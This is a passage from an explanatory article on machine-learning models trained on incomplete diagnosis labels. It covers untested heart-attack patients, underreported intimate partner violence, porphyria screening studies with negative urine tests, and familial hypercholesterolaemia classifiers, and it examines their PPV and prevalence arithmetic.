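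Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on tested patients, using 16,405 features available when the patient arrived, and then applied it to patients outside the training set. If its predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, ten times the 266 that doctors had found in this group of visits. The researchers considered this implausible. For some patients they also had the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity that the doctor had seen but the model had not. Adding the ECG to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones.

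Untested patients therefore had a lower risk than tested patients with the same record. A model trained only on tested patients overestimates untested patients' risk, while counting them all as healthy sets it at zero. Chang and Wiens's method starts from a model trained only on tested patients, so it would keep some of the overestimate.

### Using later events to find missed cases

Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to untested patients instead of guessing their test results. An untreated blockage often causes harm soon afterwards, so they counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage within 30 days. Of all untested patients, 1.1% had such an event, compared with 8.3% of those in the model's two highest risk bands, who made up 0.9% of the untested. Common clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk reaches 2%, and the top four bands,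 with 6.9% of untested patients, were all above that.

A doctor who suspects a blockage might still not test for it, for instance because the patient is too frail for treatment, but should at least order an ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at high-risk patients who lacked a heart attack test and at least one of these simple checks, and whose doctors had apparently not suspected a heart problem. Within 30 days, 4.3% of the patients with no ECG and 6.6% of those with no troponin test had an event.

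The second piece of evidence comes from differences between shifts. Triage staff influence who gets tested, and patients seen by some teams are tested more often, so two similar patients who arrive at the same hour on the same weekday can have different chances of a test. On average, arriving on a high-testing shift made no significant difference to health. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, the death rate over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points (roughly a third) lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest.

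This supports the view that some high-risk patients needed a test, but the effect seems too large to be explained by testing alone. In one example in the paper, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of the highest-risk patients and the lowest-testing shifts 16.8%. If those three extra tests per 100 patients had prevented 2.5 deaths, about four in five of the extra tests would have saved a life. A different way of grouping the shifts gives testing rates of 32.3% and 5.8%, which would mean one life saved for about every ten extra tests. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or the teams that test more may also care for patients better in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that generally better care would also have helped low-risk patients, but the sickest patients usually benefit most from it.

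Neither check can identify which untested patients had a blockage during their visit. Some later events may have had another cause or begun after the patient went home. The study also missed events that other hospitals treated, apart from deaths. The comparison between shifts provides no information about patients whom no team would test. The estimated number of worthwhile extra tests also depends heavily on which patients are assumed to benefit. Counting only the highest-risk fifth, where deaths declined, gives 15.6% of the number of tests doctors already perform. Counting every risk band in which testing looks cost-effective, based on the tested patients, gives 99.5%.

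The study also suggests how the labels are skewed. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. A model that counts untested patients as healthy would treat this difference in testing as a difference in heart attack risk, and give scores that are too low to patients whose main complaint is nausea or weakness.

### Adding a known prevalence and limits on doctors' behaviour

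If doctors act on things that are not in the record, the data alone cannot fix the risk of untested patients. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, add outside knowledge to narrow the possibilities. Their model includes an unrecorded quantity z, such as how ill the patient looks:

r = x · β + z,

p(y=1) = σ(r),

p(t=1) = σ(α · r + x · δ).

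Here r is a risk score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The coefficient α measures how strongly testing depends on risk. The coefficients δ account for everything else that affects testing, such as an age limit in a screening programme or poor access to care.

The first constraint fixes the overall prevalence at a known value. The second, which Balachandar and colleagues call the expertise constraint, sets some of the δ coefficients to zero. It assumes, for example, that a patient's height affects the chance of a cancer test only through the risk of cancer. They prove for a simpler version of the model that fixing one parameter does not, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise. The proof assumes that the fixed value is plausible given the data, so the result is not guaranteed if the prevalence is wrong.

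They applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. About 51% had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those women, or about 1.5% of all the women, were diagnosed with cancer. If the overall prevalence is set at 2%, the other 0.5% must be among the untested women, so the model has to estimate that about 1% of them have cancer. Without this constraint, the predicted risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts earlier research. Routine screening in Britain starts at 50, so the younger women who had a mammogram were unusually likely to have cancer.

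The 2% figure comes from national incidence statistics, which count diagnosed cancers, so it may be too low for a model meant to include undiagnosed ones. It may also not apply to volunteers in a research study.

Some untested women returned for a later visit, which allowed a partial check. Among the fifth of these women with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The AUC was 0.63, the same as among tested women and similar to that of established breast cancer models. These results support the risk ranking for women who returned, but they do not test the assumed prevalence.

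### Comparing groups when most cases go unreported

Some conditions have no reliable prevalence estimate. Doctors correctly diagnose only an estimated 25% of cases of intimate partner violence among their patients, and this share varies by race. In *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson estimate the relative prevalence, the prevalence in one group divided by that in another, rather than the number of cases.

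Their method, PURPLE, assumes that every diagnosis is correct, that within a group g each true case has the same chance c_g of a diagnosis, and that the same symptoms carry the same risk in every group. Then

p(s=1|x, g) = p(y=1|x) · c_g.

As in the first section, the data determine only the product of the two factors, not either factor alone. But if the estimated risks are all too high or too low by the same proportion, the error cancels in the ratio of one group's average risk to another's.

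Take two groups of 1,000 emergency patients. Violence is the cause in 20% of patients with certain injuries and 2% of other patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the injuries | 200 | 100 |
| True cases | 56 | 38 |
| Share of cases diagnosed | 25% | 50% |
| Diagnosed cases | 14 | 19 |

Group A seems less affected, judging by diagnoses. But in both groups, patients with the injuries are ten times as likely to have a diagnosis as those without, so PURPLE can give the two kinds of patient relative risks of 10 and 1. These risks total 2,800 for group A and 1,900 for group B, a ratio of 1.47, the same as 56 to 38.

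Shanmugam and colleagues applied the method to 293,297 emergency visits in the Boston database and to a US sample of 33.1 million visits from 2019. Violence was more common among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and among patients who were non-white or not legally married. It was less common at higher incomes, which matches earlier research, but the raw diagnoses showed no consistent trend with income. The results apply only to people who go to an emergency department.

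PURPLE cannot separate a higher risk from better diagnosis if the same symptoms carry different risks in different groups. Suppose a woman with a given injury is more likely than a man with the same injury to be a victim of violence. PURPLE would attribute the excess to better diagnosis of women and understate the difference between the sexes. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), an earlier version of the work, argues that the error is likely to be in this direction and that the estimate is therefore a lower bound. If the more affected group had the lower risk with the same symptoms, PURPLE would overstate the difference.

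Doctors probably also recognise violence more easily from a visible injury than from a vague complaint, which breaks the assumption of a constant c_g. Shanmugam and Pierson suggest checking whether a less restricted model predicts diagnoses better, and whether the predictions are well calibrated in each group. Failing either check is a warning, but a model can pass both and still be wrong, because both checks compare its predictions with diagnoses.

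### How retraining can widen the gap

Doctors' decisions shape the model, and once a hospital uses the model to decide whom to test, the model also shapes the next set of labels. Chang and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop, though they did not follow a model in use.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 new patients from each of two groups every year, and 20% of each group has the disease. The hospital can afford 1,000 tests a year. In the first year, doctors test 600 patients from group A and 400 from group B, chosen at random within each group. The hospital counts everyone else as healthy and trains a model that scores each group by the share of its patients labelled positive. Every year it retrains the model and moves 100 tests from the lower-scoring group to the higher-scoring one.

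| Year | Tests, A and B | Positive results, A and B | Score after training, A and B | Missed cases in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600, 400 | 120, 80 | 12%, 8% | 120 |
| 2 | 700, 300 | 140, 60 | 14%, 6% | 140 |
| 3 | 800, 200 | 160, 40 | 16%, 4% | 160 |
| 4 | 900, 100 | 180, 20 | 18%, 2% | 180 |

By the fourth year, group A's score is nine times group B's, although the groups are equally ill. The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because the hospital finds 200 cases every year and each new set of labels seems to confirm that group A has the higher risk. Separate cut-offs for each group would not help if the hospital based them on the same labels. If it had divided the tests in proportion to the scores, the gap would have stayed at its first-year size.

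The error is visible here in the share of positive tests, which is 20% in both groups every year. Real hospitals can't rely on this sign, because doctors choose whom to test. If they test only the most obvious cases in group B, the share of positive tests is a poor guide to the patients they leave out.

### Testing some unflagged patients at random

A hospital can solve this problem by testing a random sample of the patients whom neither the model nor a doctor has selected. In the fourth year, group B has 900 untested patients. If the hospital tests 100 of them at random, it should find about 20 cases. Each tested patient represents nine in the group, so the estimate is 180 missed cases, with a margin of error of about 70 either way. Retraining the model with these weights raises group B's score from 2% to 20%.

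Because the patients are chosen at random, the sample also reflects whatever doctors noticed but did not record. It gives a direct estimate of the model's sensitivity without assuming SCAR or a prevalence. It also provides labels for the kinds of patient doctors never test, about whom Chang and Wiens's method can learn nothing. The hospital has to repeat the sampling each time it retrains the model, or the loop can start again.

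Random testing suits a cheap and safe test, such as a blood test. It would be hard to justify for catheterization, which can cause kidney failure or a stroke, so heart attack researchers have to rely on accidental differences in testing, such as those between shifts. Some patients will also decline random testing, and those who accept may differ from those who don't.

The sample must also be large if the disease is rare. If one in 1,000 unflagged patients has it, 1,000 random tests will find one case on average, and more than a third of the time they will find none.

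## Acute hepatic porphyria: seven flagged patients tested, none positive

Acute hepatic porphyria (AHP) is a group of rare inherited diseases that disrupt haem production. Haem is the part of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Two intermediate products, porphobilinogen (PBG) and aminolevulinic acid (ALA), build up and damage the nerves. Patients have attacks of severe abdominal pain, often with vomiting, muscle weakness or a racing heart. *AGA Clinical Practice Update on Diagnosis and Management of Acute Hepatic Porphyrias* (Wang, Bonkovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 1 in 100,000 people have symptoms, around 90% of them women. Diagnosis takes 15 years on average. Between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 1,785 people carry a mutation for the most common type, but only about 1% of carriers fall ill, so Wang and colleagues advise against genetic tests for initial screening.

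The usual first test is safe, costs about $70 and measures PBG in a single urine sample. Researchers can therefore offer it to the patients a model flags, instead of relying on charts as the myelofibrosis team did. Two American groups have done so.

### The Oregon model

Cohen, Chamberlin and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting rare diseases in electronic health records using machine learning*, used 205,571 records from Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU). About 200,000 belonged to primary care patients. To make sure they had enough cases, the researchers added 5,571 patients whose records mentioned porphyria or hemin, a drug used to treat it.

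Only 47 patients had the code for acute intermittent porphyria, the most common type. A medical student, supervised by clinicians, read their charts and confirmed the disease in 30. For the other 17, the code was the only evidence, perhaps because a doctor had entered it while ruling the disease out.

The researchers treated everyone else as healthy. The disease is so rare that a few hidden cases barely change the healthy group as a whole. But the team trained the final model on all the patients and then used it to score the same patients. Any hidden case had therefore been labelled healthy in the training data, which would tend to lower that patient's score. Cross-validation avoids this by scoring each patient with a model trained only on other patients.

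Each feature was the number of times a diagnosis, drug, test, word or pair of words appeared in a patient's record. The team kept features that were statistically associated with the disease and appeared in the records of at least four of the 30 cases. They then removed by hand any that referred directly to porphyria or its treatment, which left 141. The strongest predictors included unexplained abdominal pain, pelvic pain, nausea and vomiting, drugs for pain and nausea, and frequent urine tests. The model was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between cases and non-cases and scores each patient by their distance from it.

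In cross-validation, the AUC was 0.775 and the average precision was 6%. About three of the 100 highest-ranked patients were known cases. These figures are uncertain because there were only 30 cases, which gives the AUC a margin of error of roughly ±0.10 from chance alone. They are probably also too high, because the team chose the features using all 30 cases, including those it later held out for testing.

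### From 100 charts to 22 candidates

About 22,000 other patients had scores in the same range as the known cases, too many to review. The team read the charts of the 100 highest-ranked patients who had no mention of porphyria, no related code and no porphyria test. The reviewer looked for three groups of symptoms: abdominal pain, central nervous system problems and peripheral nerve damage.

The reviewer judged a test "likely indicated" for four patients, who had unexplained symptoms from all three groups and a long history, and "possibly indicated" for another 18, who had unexplained symptoms from at least one group. Ten patients had died. The remaining 68 had another explanation for their symptoms or did not fit the disease well.

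Cohen and colleagues compare these 22 patients, who might benefit from a test, with the 0.002 people they would expect to have the disease among 200 chosen at random. They call the improvement potentially transformative, but a patient who might benefit from a test does not necessarily have the disease.

The team also read the charts of 100 high-ranked patients whose notes mentioned porphyria but who had no code or recorded test for it. Most mentions were incidental. In 30 charts, the word came from standard paperwork for liver transplants, and in 18 from warnings about a treatment. But four charts mentioned a diagnosis of AHP, so some of the patients the model was trained to classify as healthy may have been uncoded cases.

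### Seven urine tests

In *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2022) report offering the 22 candidates a free PBG test. The researchers were not involved in the patients' care, so they first asked each patient's clinician for permission.

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the chart review | 22 |
| Researchers could reach a clinician | 16 |
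| Clinician gave permission | 13 |
| Patient agreed to take part | 9 |
| Patient took the test | 7 |
| Positive result | 0 |

The six patients whose clinicians the team could not reach had died or moved away. Three clinicians refused because they did not think a test was appropriate. Four patients never replied, one did not return the consent form and one withdrew. The study took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people were avoiding hospitals. All seven patients who took the test had almost no detectable PBG.

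Hersh and colleagues suggest several reasons why none of the seven patients tested positive. OHSU is a referral centre for rare diseases and may already have found most of its cases. If 1 in 100,000 people have the disease with symptoms, a group of this size would contain about two of them, and OHSU already knew of 30. The symptoms are also common in other conditions, and the model may have ranked the wrong patients highest. They propose lowering the cut-off to include more patients in future, but patients further down the list should be less likely to have the disease.

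They also argue that the project had value because it found at least seven people with unexplained symptoms who were suitable for a test they had never had. This argument is reasonable for a $70 urine test, but less so for a biopsy. The project also had a benefit that did not depend on the model. The team confirmed 30 patients by searching for codes and reading charts, and most of them had been unknown to OHSU's porphyria specialist.

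### What zero out of seven rules out

If a share p of the candidates have the disease and the test is always right, the chance that n tests are all negative is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability of seven negative results is 5% when the true PPV is 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%. This is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the PPV. If the true PPV were higher, seven negative results would happen less than 5% of the time.

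| True PPV | Chance that seven tests are all negative | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding a case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5 |
| 35% | 5% | 7 |
| 20% | 21% | 14 |
| 5% | 70% | 59 |
| 1% | 93% | 299 |

The result is strong evidence against most of the candidates having AHP, but it hardly counts against a PPV of 5%. A PPV of 5% would still be useful because the test is cheap, and the clinic would spend about $1,400 on tests for each case it found.

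If the PPV were 5%, the team would have needed to test 59 patients for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Only seven of the 22 candidates took the test, so at the same rate the team would have needed about 185 candidates, and would have had to read about 840 charts to find them. Even then, the PPV would be uncertain, because one positive result in 59 tests is compatible with a PPV from almost zero to about 9%.

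The model's results also suggest that the team should have expected no positive tests. Known cases made up 3.1% of the top 100 patients in cross-validation, about 210 times their share of all patients. The following estimates assume that the model is equally good at finding undiagnosed cases and that the chart review keeps every one. If undiagnosed AHP affects 1 in 100,000 patients, the top 100 would contain about 0.2 cases, and seven tests would have a 93% chance of finding none. If OHSU has as many undiagnosed cases as known ones, the top 100 would contain about three, and the chance of finding none would still be about 30%.

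A negative test is also less conclusive between attacks. According to Wang and colleagues, 15% to 44% of patients with sporadic attacks of the most common type have normal results when they have no symptoms. If the test missed 44% of cases, the upper limit on the PPV would rise from 35% to 62%. That miss rate is probably too high for the Oregon patients, because a normal result in someone with frequent symptoms probably rules the disease out.

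### Many diseases look like porphyria

A record that resembles a known case is strong evidence of the disease only if few people without it have similar records. The review *Clinically Important Features of Porphyrin and Heme Metabolism and the Porphyrias* reports that abdominal pain occurs in 85% to 95% of AHP attacks and vomiting in 43% to 88%, but that no symptom is specific to the disease. Among the top 100 patients in Oregon, other explanations for the symptoms included recent surgery, inflammatory bowel disease, cancer, chemotherapy and gallbladder disease.

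If 90% of people with AHP and 0.5% of everyone else had a certain pattern of pain and nausea, the pattern would be 180 times as common in people with the disease. But a million people would include nine who had the pattern with AHP and about 5,000 who had it without AHP. A patient with the pattern would have roughly a 1 in 560 chance of having AHP.

Removing patients whose pain has a known cause helps, but many remain. In *Features of Undiagnosed Abdominal Pain and Diagnostic Status of Acute Hepatic Porphyria*, a study of 1,915 patients with abdominal pain at six Japanese institutions, doctors had found no cause for the pain in 317. Diehl-Wiesenecker, Blaschke and colleagues (2023), in *Detect Acute Porphyrias in Emergency Departments (DePorED)*, tested 68 patients with unexplained abdominal pain in three German emergency departments. None had AHP, which puts an upper limit of about 4% on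 the share with the disease.

A Turkish study had more success without a machine-learning model. In *Acute hepatic porphyria masquerading as familial Mediterranean fever*, Musayeva, İşat and colleagues (2026) studied 104 patients with suspected familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that also causes repeated abdominal pain. All 104 had some feature that did not fit this diagnosis, such as no confirming genetic result or unusually long attacks. The researchers asked the patients to collect a urine sample during their next attack, keep it cold and dark, and send it to the laboratory within 24 hours.

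Five of the 104 (4.8%) met the criteria for AHP. Genetic tests found a relevant variant in three of them. The other two declined genetic testing, and their PBG levels, 10.4 and 10.8, were just above the cut-off of 10. Counting only the three with a variant gives 2.9%. Even so, a PPV of a few per cent seems achievable when researchers choose patients with a doubtful diagnosis and test them during an attack.

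The Turkish results also suggest which features are most informative. Everyone in the study had abdominal pain, so pain could not separate the two diseases. Urinary incontinence occurred in two of the five patients with AHP and one of the other 99. Five cases are too few to measure this difference reliably. Still, a model that gives most weight to pain and nausea may mainly find people with common digestive diseases.

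### Traces of diagnosis and treatment

The Oregon model learned from the records of diagnosed patients, which changed after the diagnosis. In early versions, one of the most important features was cimetidine, a drug for stomach acid. An OHSU specialist sometimes prescribed it for porphyria because it also blocks part of heme production. The model had therefore learned one doctor's prescribing habit, which could not help find undiagnosed patients. The team noticed this and removed the feature.

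Other traces are harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues attribute the frequent urine tests to emergency visits and hospital stays, but doctors may have ordered some of them while looking for a diagnosis or during later care. Some of the painkillers and anti-nausea drugs, which doctors use to treat attacks, may also date from those periods. A clinician can spot a drug that is specific to porphyria, but cannot tell from a total count how many doses of a common painkiller came after the diagnosis.

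Counting events over the whole record also favours people with long histories. Of the 100 top-ranked patients with no mention of porphyria, 86 had visits spread over at least four years. Someone in the first year of the disease, who would gain most from an early diagnosis, has had little time to build up such a record.

How patients reach a diagnosis also affects who becomes a labelled case. Schmolly, Rudrapatna and Beaven (2024), in *Recommendations for recognizing and diagnosing Acute Hepatic Porphyria in atypical patient populations*, studied 27 UCLA patients who had tested positive. Six had referred themselves, according to the published version of the study, and a veterinarian had referred another. Patients who are less persistent or less lucky may never get a label, so the SCAR assumption is doubtful here. With only 30 cases, a model can learn little about the kinds of patient who are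 missing.

### A second attempt in California

Bhasuran, Schmolly and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing diagnostic delays in Acute Hepatic Porphyria using electronic health records data*, criticised the Oregon model for using information from after the diagnosis. Their own study combined records from UCLA and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and split the task into two models:

- The referral models, one for each hospital, predicted whether a doctor would refer a patient for AHP testing. The team trained them on 747 referred patients and 99,849 others who had seen a doctor about abdominal pain.
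- The diagnosis model predicted whether a tested patient would have the disease. The team trained it on 72 confirmed cases and 347 patients whom doctors had tested and found not to have it.

The second model therefore had confirmed negatives, unlike the Oregon model. To remove traces of diagnosis, the team deleted everything from the day of referral onwards for the referral models, and from the day of the first AHP test onwards for the diagnosis model. In the diagnosis model's data, notes written between referral and the test could still reveal that a doctor suspected porphyria.

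The diagnosis model had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 90% on patients held back from training. But 23 of the 38 UCLA patients in this group had AHP, compared with 49 of the 381 from UCSF. Any feature that merely distinguishes one hospital's records from the other's would have helped the model predict the disease.

The UCSF referral model had a reported PPV of 84%. Given its sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 85%, this is possible only if nearly half the patients it was tested on had a referral. In the full UCSF group, 1.3% did, and at that rate the PPV would be about 7%.

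The team then looked for current patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of referral and at least a 50% predicted chance of testing positive. It found 406 and expected 14 new diagnoses if a fifth of them took part, or 17% of about 81 tests. The team contacted 372 patients, but only ten completed the test, and all were negative.

Ten negative results put the upper limit on the PPV at 26%. If the PPV were the expected 17%, there would be a 15% chance of finding no cases among ten patients. But if each patient had at least a 50% chance of testing positive, the chance of ten negatives would be at most 0.1%. As in the heart attack study, a model trained only on tested patients evidently overestimated the risk of untested ones.

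Requiring a 10% chance of referral was meant to limit this problem by excluding patients unlike those doctors test, but it also excludes some people a screening programme should find. Bhasuran and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot identify patients who have almost no chance of a diagnosis at their hospital, such as young women whose complaints doctors dismiss and people who cannot afford repeated visits.

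The team also reports that the models could have identified 71% of the UCSF cases before they were diagnosed, by an average of 1.2 years. But the team had retrained the final models on all the data, including these patients, so the figure is probably too high. The figure also does not show how many people without AHP the models would have flagged in the same years.

Bhasuran and colleagues say the negative results were partly to be expected for a rare disease, and they call for studies with better recruitment and more hospitals. At their participation rate, testing 59 people would require contacting about 2,200.

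Schmolly has since founded a company, ZebraMD, to develop the approach. In a white paper, Schmolly, Graham and Newman (2026) describe the histories of 87 AHP patients at the two hospitals and doctors' opinions of an app that gives advice on rare diseases. Doctors had to type a disease, code or genetic variant into the app themselves, and the white paper reports no test results for patients flagged by an algorithm.

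### The drug maker's role

Alnylam Pharmaceuticals, which makes the AHP drug givosiran, funded the Oregon model, employed four of its authors, and helped design the algorithm and prepare the manuscript. Cohen and colleagues state that the company had no role in the evaluation or data analysis and no access to individual patients' records. Alnylam also partly funded the follow-up, but Hersh and colleagues state that it was not directly involved in the research.

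Alnylam approached the UCSF Porphyria Center about developing an algorithm, according to UCSF Health's *Using AI to Improve Detection of Rare Diseases*. It provided part of the funding, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. Alnylam has a commercial interest in finding more patients, although Wang and colleagues recommend its drug givosiran only for people with recurrent attacks, usually defined as four or more a year. An estimated 3% to 5% of patients with symptoms have attacks that often.

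Both research groups published their negative results. UCSF Health's article about the algorithm includes the 71% figure but not the ten negative tests.

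## Familial hypercholesterolaemia: from a flagged record to a diagnosis

Familial hypercholesterolaemia (FH) is an inherited disorder that from birth raises LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls. Unlike acute hepatic porphyria, it is common, affecting about 1 in 250 people, and a routine blood test measures its main sign. Myers, Knowles and colleagues (2019) report in *Precision screening for familial hypercholesterolaemia* that, without treatment, FH leads to early heart and artery disease in half of men and a quarter of women. Statins and newer drugs greatly reduce the risk, especially if patients start them young. But people with FH usually feel well until their arteries are damaged, and estimates of how many Americans with FH have been diagnosed range from under 10% to 20%.

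One faulty copy of a gene is enough to cause FH, so each brother, sister or child of a patient has a 50% chance of having it too. Doctors can therefore test the relatives of each diagnosed patient, which is called cascade screening. A Dutch national programme found more than 28,000 people with FH between 1994 and 2014.

Doctors diagnose FH with a genetic test for harmful variants in the genes *LDLR*, *APOB* or *PCSK9*, or with clinical criteria based on cholesterol levels, family history and physical signs. The Dutch Lipid Clinic Network (DLCN) criteria, for example, give points for very high LDL, early heart disease in the patient or family, and cholesterol deposits in the tendons. A score of 3 to 5 means "possible" FH, 6 to 8 "probable" and above 8 "definite".

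### The Stanford classifier

The FH Foundation, an American patient organisation now called the Family Heart Foundation, started the FIND FH programme to search health records for undiagnosed patients. In the programme's first large study, *Finding missed cases of familial hypercholesterolemia in health systems using machine learning* (2019), Banda, Sarraju and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on diagnosis codes, prescriptions, laboratory results and terms from doctors' notes at Stanford.

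The labelled positives were 197 patients with probable or definite FH from a specialist FH clinic. Of these, 66 had a known harmful variant, 26 had a genetic test that found none, and 105 had never had the test.

The 6,590 non-cases came from a pool of 35,562 other patients. All had visited Stanford more than once, including at least once in the previous two years, and had high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats, coronary disease or a past heart attack. The team excluded people with kidney or liver conditions that also raise LDL, and matched the groups by age, sex and length of record. This made the task realistically hard, because an FH patient is easy to distinguish from a healthy 25-year-old. But nobody examined the non-cases for FH, so they were unlabelled.

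The team trained the classifier on 180 cases and 5,400 non-cases and tested it on the other 17 cases and 1,190 non-cases. They repeated this with ten different splits and kept the best classifier. It had a PPV of 88% and a sensitivity of 75%, so it flagged about 13 of the 17 cases and two of the non-cases. On records from Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, the PPV was 85% and the sensitivity 68%.

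Banda and colleagues assumed that 1 in 70 patients at high cardiovascular risk has FH. If nine in ten of those are undiagnosed, the 1,190 non-cases should have included about 15 hidden cases, almost as many as the labelled ones. With a sensitivity of 75%, the classifier would have flagged about 11 of them, but it flagged only two non-cases. Either hidden cases were much rarer than the team assumed, or the classifier misses most of them because they do not resemble the clinic's patients. Some of its strongest features support the second explanation, because they suggest someone whose cholesterol is already being treated. They include prescriptions for ezetimibe, a drug often added to a statin, and notes that mention a cardiology clinic or red meat.

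A screening programme also has no reason to contact the 13 known patients, who account for nearly all of the 88%. The chart review is more relevant because it covered 100 flagged patients from outside the original dataset. In the top group, with predicted probabilities of at least 90%, reviewers judged that 47 of 56 patients (84%) had FH. Across the whole review, only three of the confirmed patients already had a diagnosis.

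However, 39 of those 47 had only possible FH. Seven had probable and one had definite FH, so by the standard the team used for its training cases, the classifier was right about 8 of 56 patients, or 14%. The true figure is probably in between. Charts often lack the family history and examination findings that count towards the diagnostic score, so some of the 39 would score higher in a clinic.

### How prevalence changes the PPV

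If π is the prevalence among the patients whom a model screens, then

PPV = sensitivity · π / [sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)].

FH affected 1.4% of the patients in the Stanford test set (17 of 1,207), compared with about 0.4% of the general population. The table applies the classifier's error rates to 100,000 people at each prevalence.

| | 1.4%, as in the test set | 0.4%, as in the population |
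|---|---|---|
| People with FH | 1,408 | 400 |
| Flagged, with FH | 1,056 | 300 |
| Flagged, without FH | 144 | 146 |
| PPV | 88% | 67% |

Nearly everyone in both columns is free of FH, so the number of false positives hardly changes, but there are far fewer true cases to find.

Cases made up 2.9% of all the patients in the study, and mistaking that for their share of the test set would give a PPV of about 50% in the general population instead of 67%. The published specificity of 99% is too rough to use. It would mean 12 false positives in the test set and a PPV there of only 52%, so the actual specificity must have been about 99.85%. Using exactly 99% would give a PPV of 23% in the general population.

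The 67% figure is uncertain because it is based on about two false positives. Allowing for chance, it could be anywhere from about 33% to 94%. It also depends on the classifier having the same false positive rate in the general population as among Stanford's heart patients. The rate would probably be lower among young and healthy people.

Banda and colleagues had 466 cases and 5,000 non-cases in their Geisinger test, but used only 71 cases at a time to keep the prevalence at one case per 70 non-cases. With all 466, the same error rates would have given a PPV of about 97%.

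Lower specificity produces more false positives, as a British study shows. Akyea, Qureshi and colleagues (2020), in *Performance and clinical utility of supervised machine-learning approaches in detecting familial hypercholesterolaemia*, used the records of 4 million primary care patients with a cholesterol measurement, of whom 0.2% had a diagnosis of FH. Two of their models had similar AUCs of about 0.89 but flagged very different numbers of people. The table assumes a prevalence of 1 in 250 and an average practice with about 2,640 patients whose cholesterol has been measured.

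| | Deep learning | Ensemble of models |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73% | 31% |
| Specificity | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| PPV | 2.8% | 15.5% |
| Patients to review per practice | 264 | 19 |
| Cases found per practice | about 8 | about 3 |

At the recorded prevalence of 0.2%, the two PPVs would be about 1.4% and 8%. The actual PPVs depend on the true prevalence, which is uncertain because we don't know how many people with FH have no code.

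### More than a million flagged Americans

Myers and colleagues built a version of FIND FH that needs no doctors' notes, so it can run on national data. They trained it on 939 patients whom specialists had diagnosed with FH and 83,136 "presumed controls" from four health systems. Its PPV was 85% and its sensitivity 45%, again with about one case for every 70 controls.

They then applied the model to a commercial database of 170 million Americans, and it flagged 1,331,759 of them. Doctors assessed 45 of these patients and judged that 39 (87%) had at least possible FH. At Oregon Health & Science University, the model flagged 866 of 173,733 patients, and reviewers judged that 79 of the 103 whose charts they read (77%) had at least possible FH. Patients were included in these counts if they met any one of three sets of clinical criteria, or if the doctor believed they had FH.

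The 45 reviewed patients were far from typical of everyone flagged. The researchers found the doctors through professional contacts and chose FH experts with at least five flagged patients each. Of the reviewed patients, 96% had laboratory results available and 69% were taking a statin, compared with 23% and 39% of everyone flagged. The Oregon reviewers likewise chose patients with at least one LDL result.

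A PPV of 87% can't be right for the whole country if FH affects 1 in 250 people. A database of 170 million would then contain about 680,000 people with FH, so the model's PPV would be 51% even if it had flagged every one of them. Myers and colleagues assume that the database covers nearly all of the country's 1.3 million undiagnosed cases. On that assumption, a sensitivity of 45% gives about 585,000 true cases among those flagged and a PPV of 44%.

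The model found patients whom a simple rule would miss. Fewer than half of the people the reviewers confirmed had a recorded LDL above 190 mg/dL, a common threshold for suspecting FH. The others often had no such reading because they were on treatment or had never had the test. But the researchers applied this rule only to patients the model had already flagged, so the comparison leaves out any cases the rule would catch and the model would miss.

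### Clinical and genetic definitions of a case

Much of the disagreement over the PPV comes from how FH is defined. Two further sources report how often flagged patients turned out to have FH. Sheth, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of a Machine-Learning Algorithm in the Electronic Health Record*, ran the model at Penn Medicine and invited patients to a clinic. Reeskamp, Annink and Schonck (2024), in *Familial Hypercholesterolemia Detection Through Machine Learning Algorithms*, discuss one study with genetic results and another, by Kim and colleagues, in which clinicians reviewed records.

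| What counted as FH | Flagged patients | Share with FH |
|---|---|---|
| At least possible FH, national sample | 45 | 87% |
| At least possible FH, Oregon | 103 | 77% |
| Diagnosis after a clinic visit, Penn | 153 | 30% |
| Probable or definite FH, Penn | 414 | 29% |
| "Highly likely" on record review, Kim and colleagues | 439 | 28% |
| Harmful variant | 573 | 6% |

The researchers chose these patients in different ways, so the definition does not explain the whole range. The Kim figure leaves out 32 people who already had a diagnosis. That study called the remaining 318 flagged patients "suspected FH". Reeskamp and colleagues question this label because the reviewers did not suspect FH in any of those patients.

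Many people who meet the clinical criteria have no harmful variant. Jones, Brownson and Williams (2021), in *Applying implementation science to improve care for familial hypercholesterolemia*, report that 25% to 68% of patients had a variant in studies that searched records using clinical criteria. The share is higher when the criteria are strict. In a Spanish study, *Improving Familial Hypercholesterolemia Index Case Detection*, 57 of 84 patients (68%) with probable or definite FH had a variant. In *Diagnostic Yield and Clinical Phenotype in a Lithuanian Familial Hypercholesterolemia Cohort*, which covered anyone doctors at one hospital suspected of having FH, 13 of 48 (27%) did.

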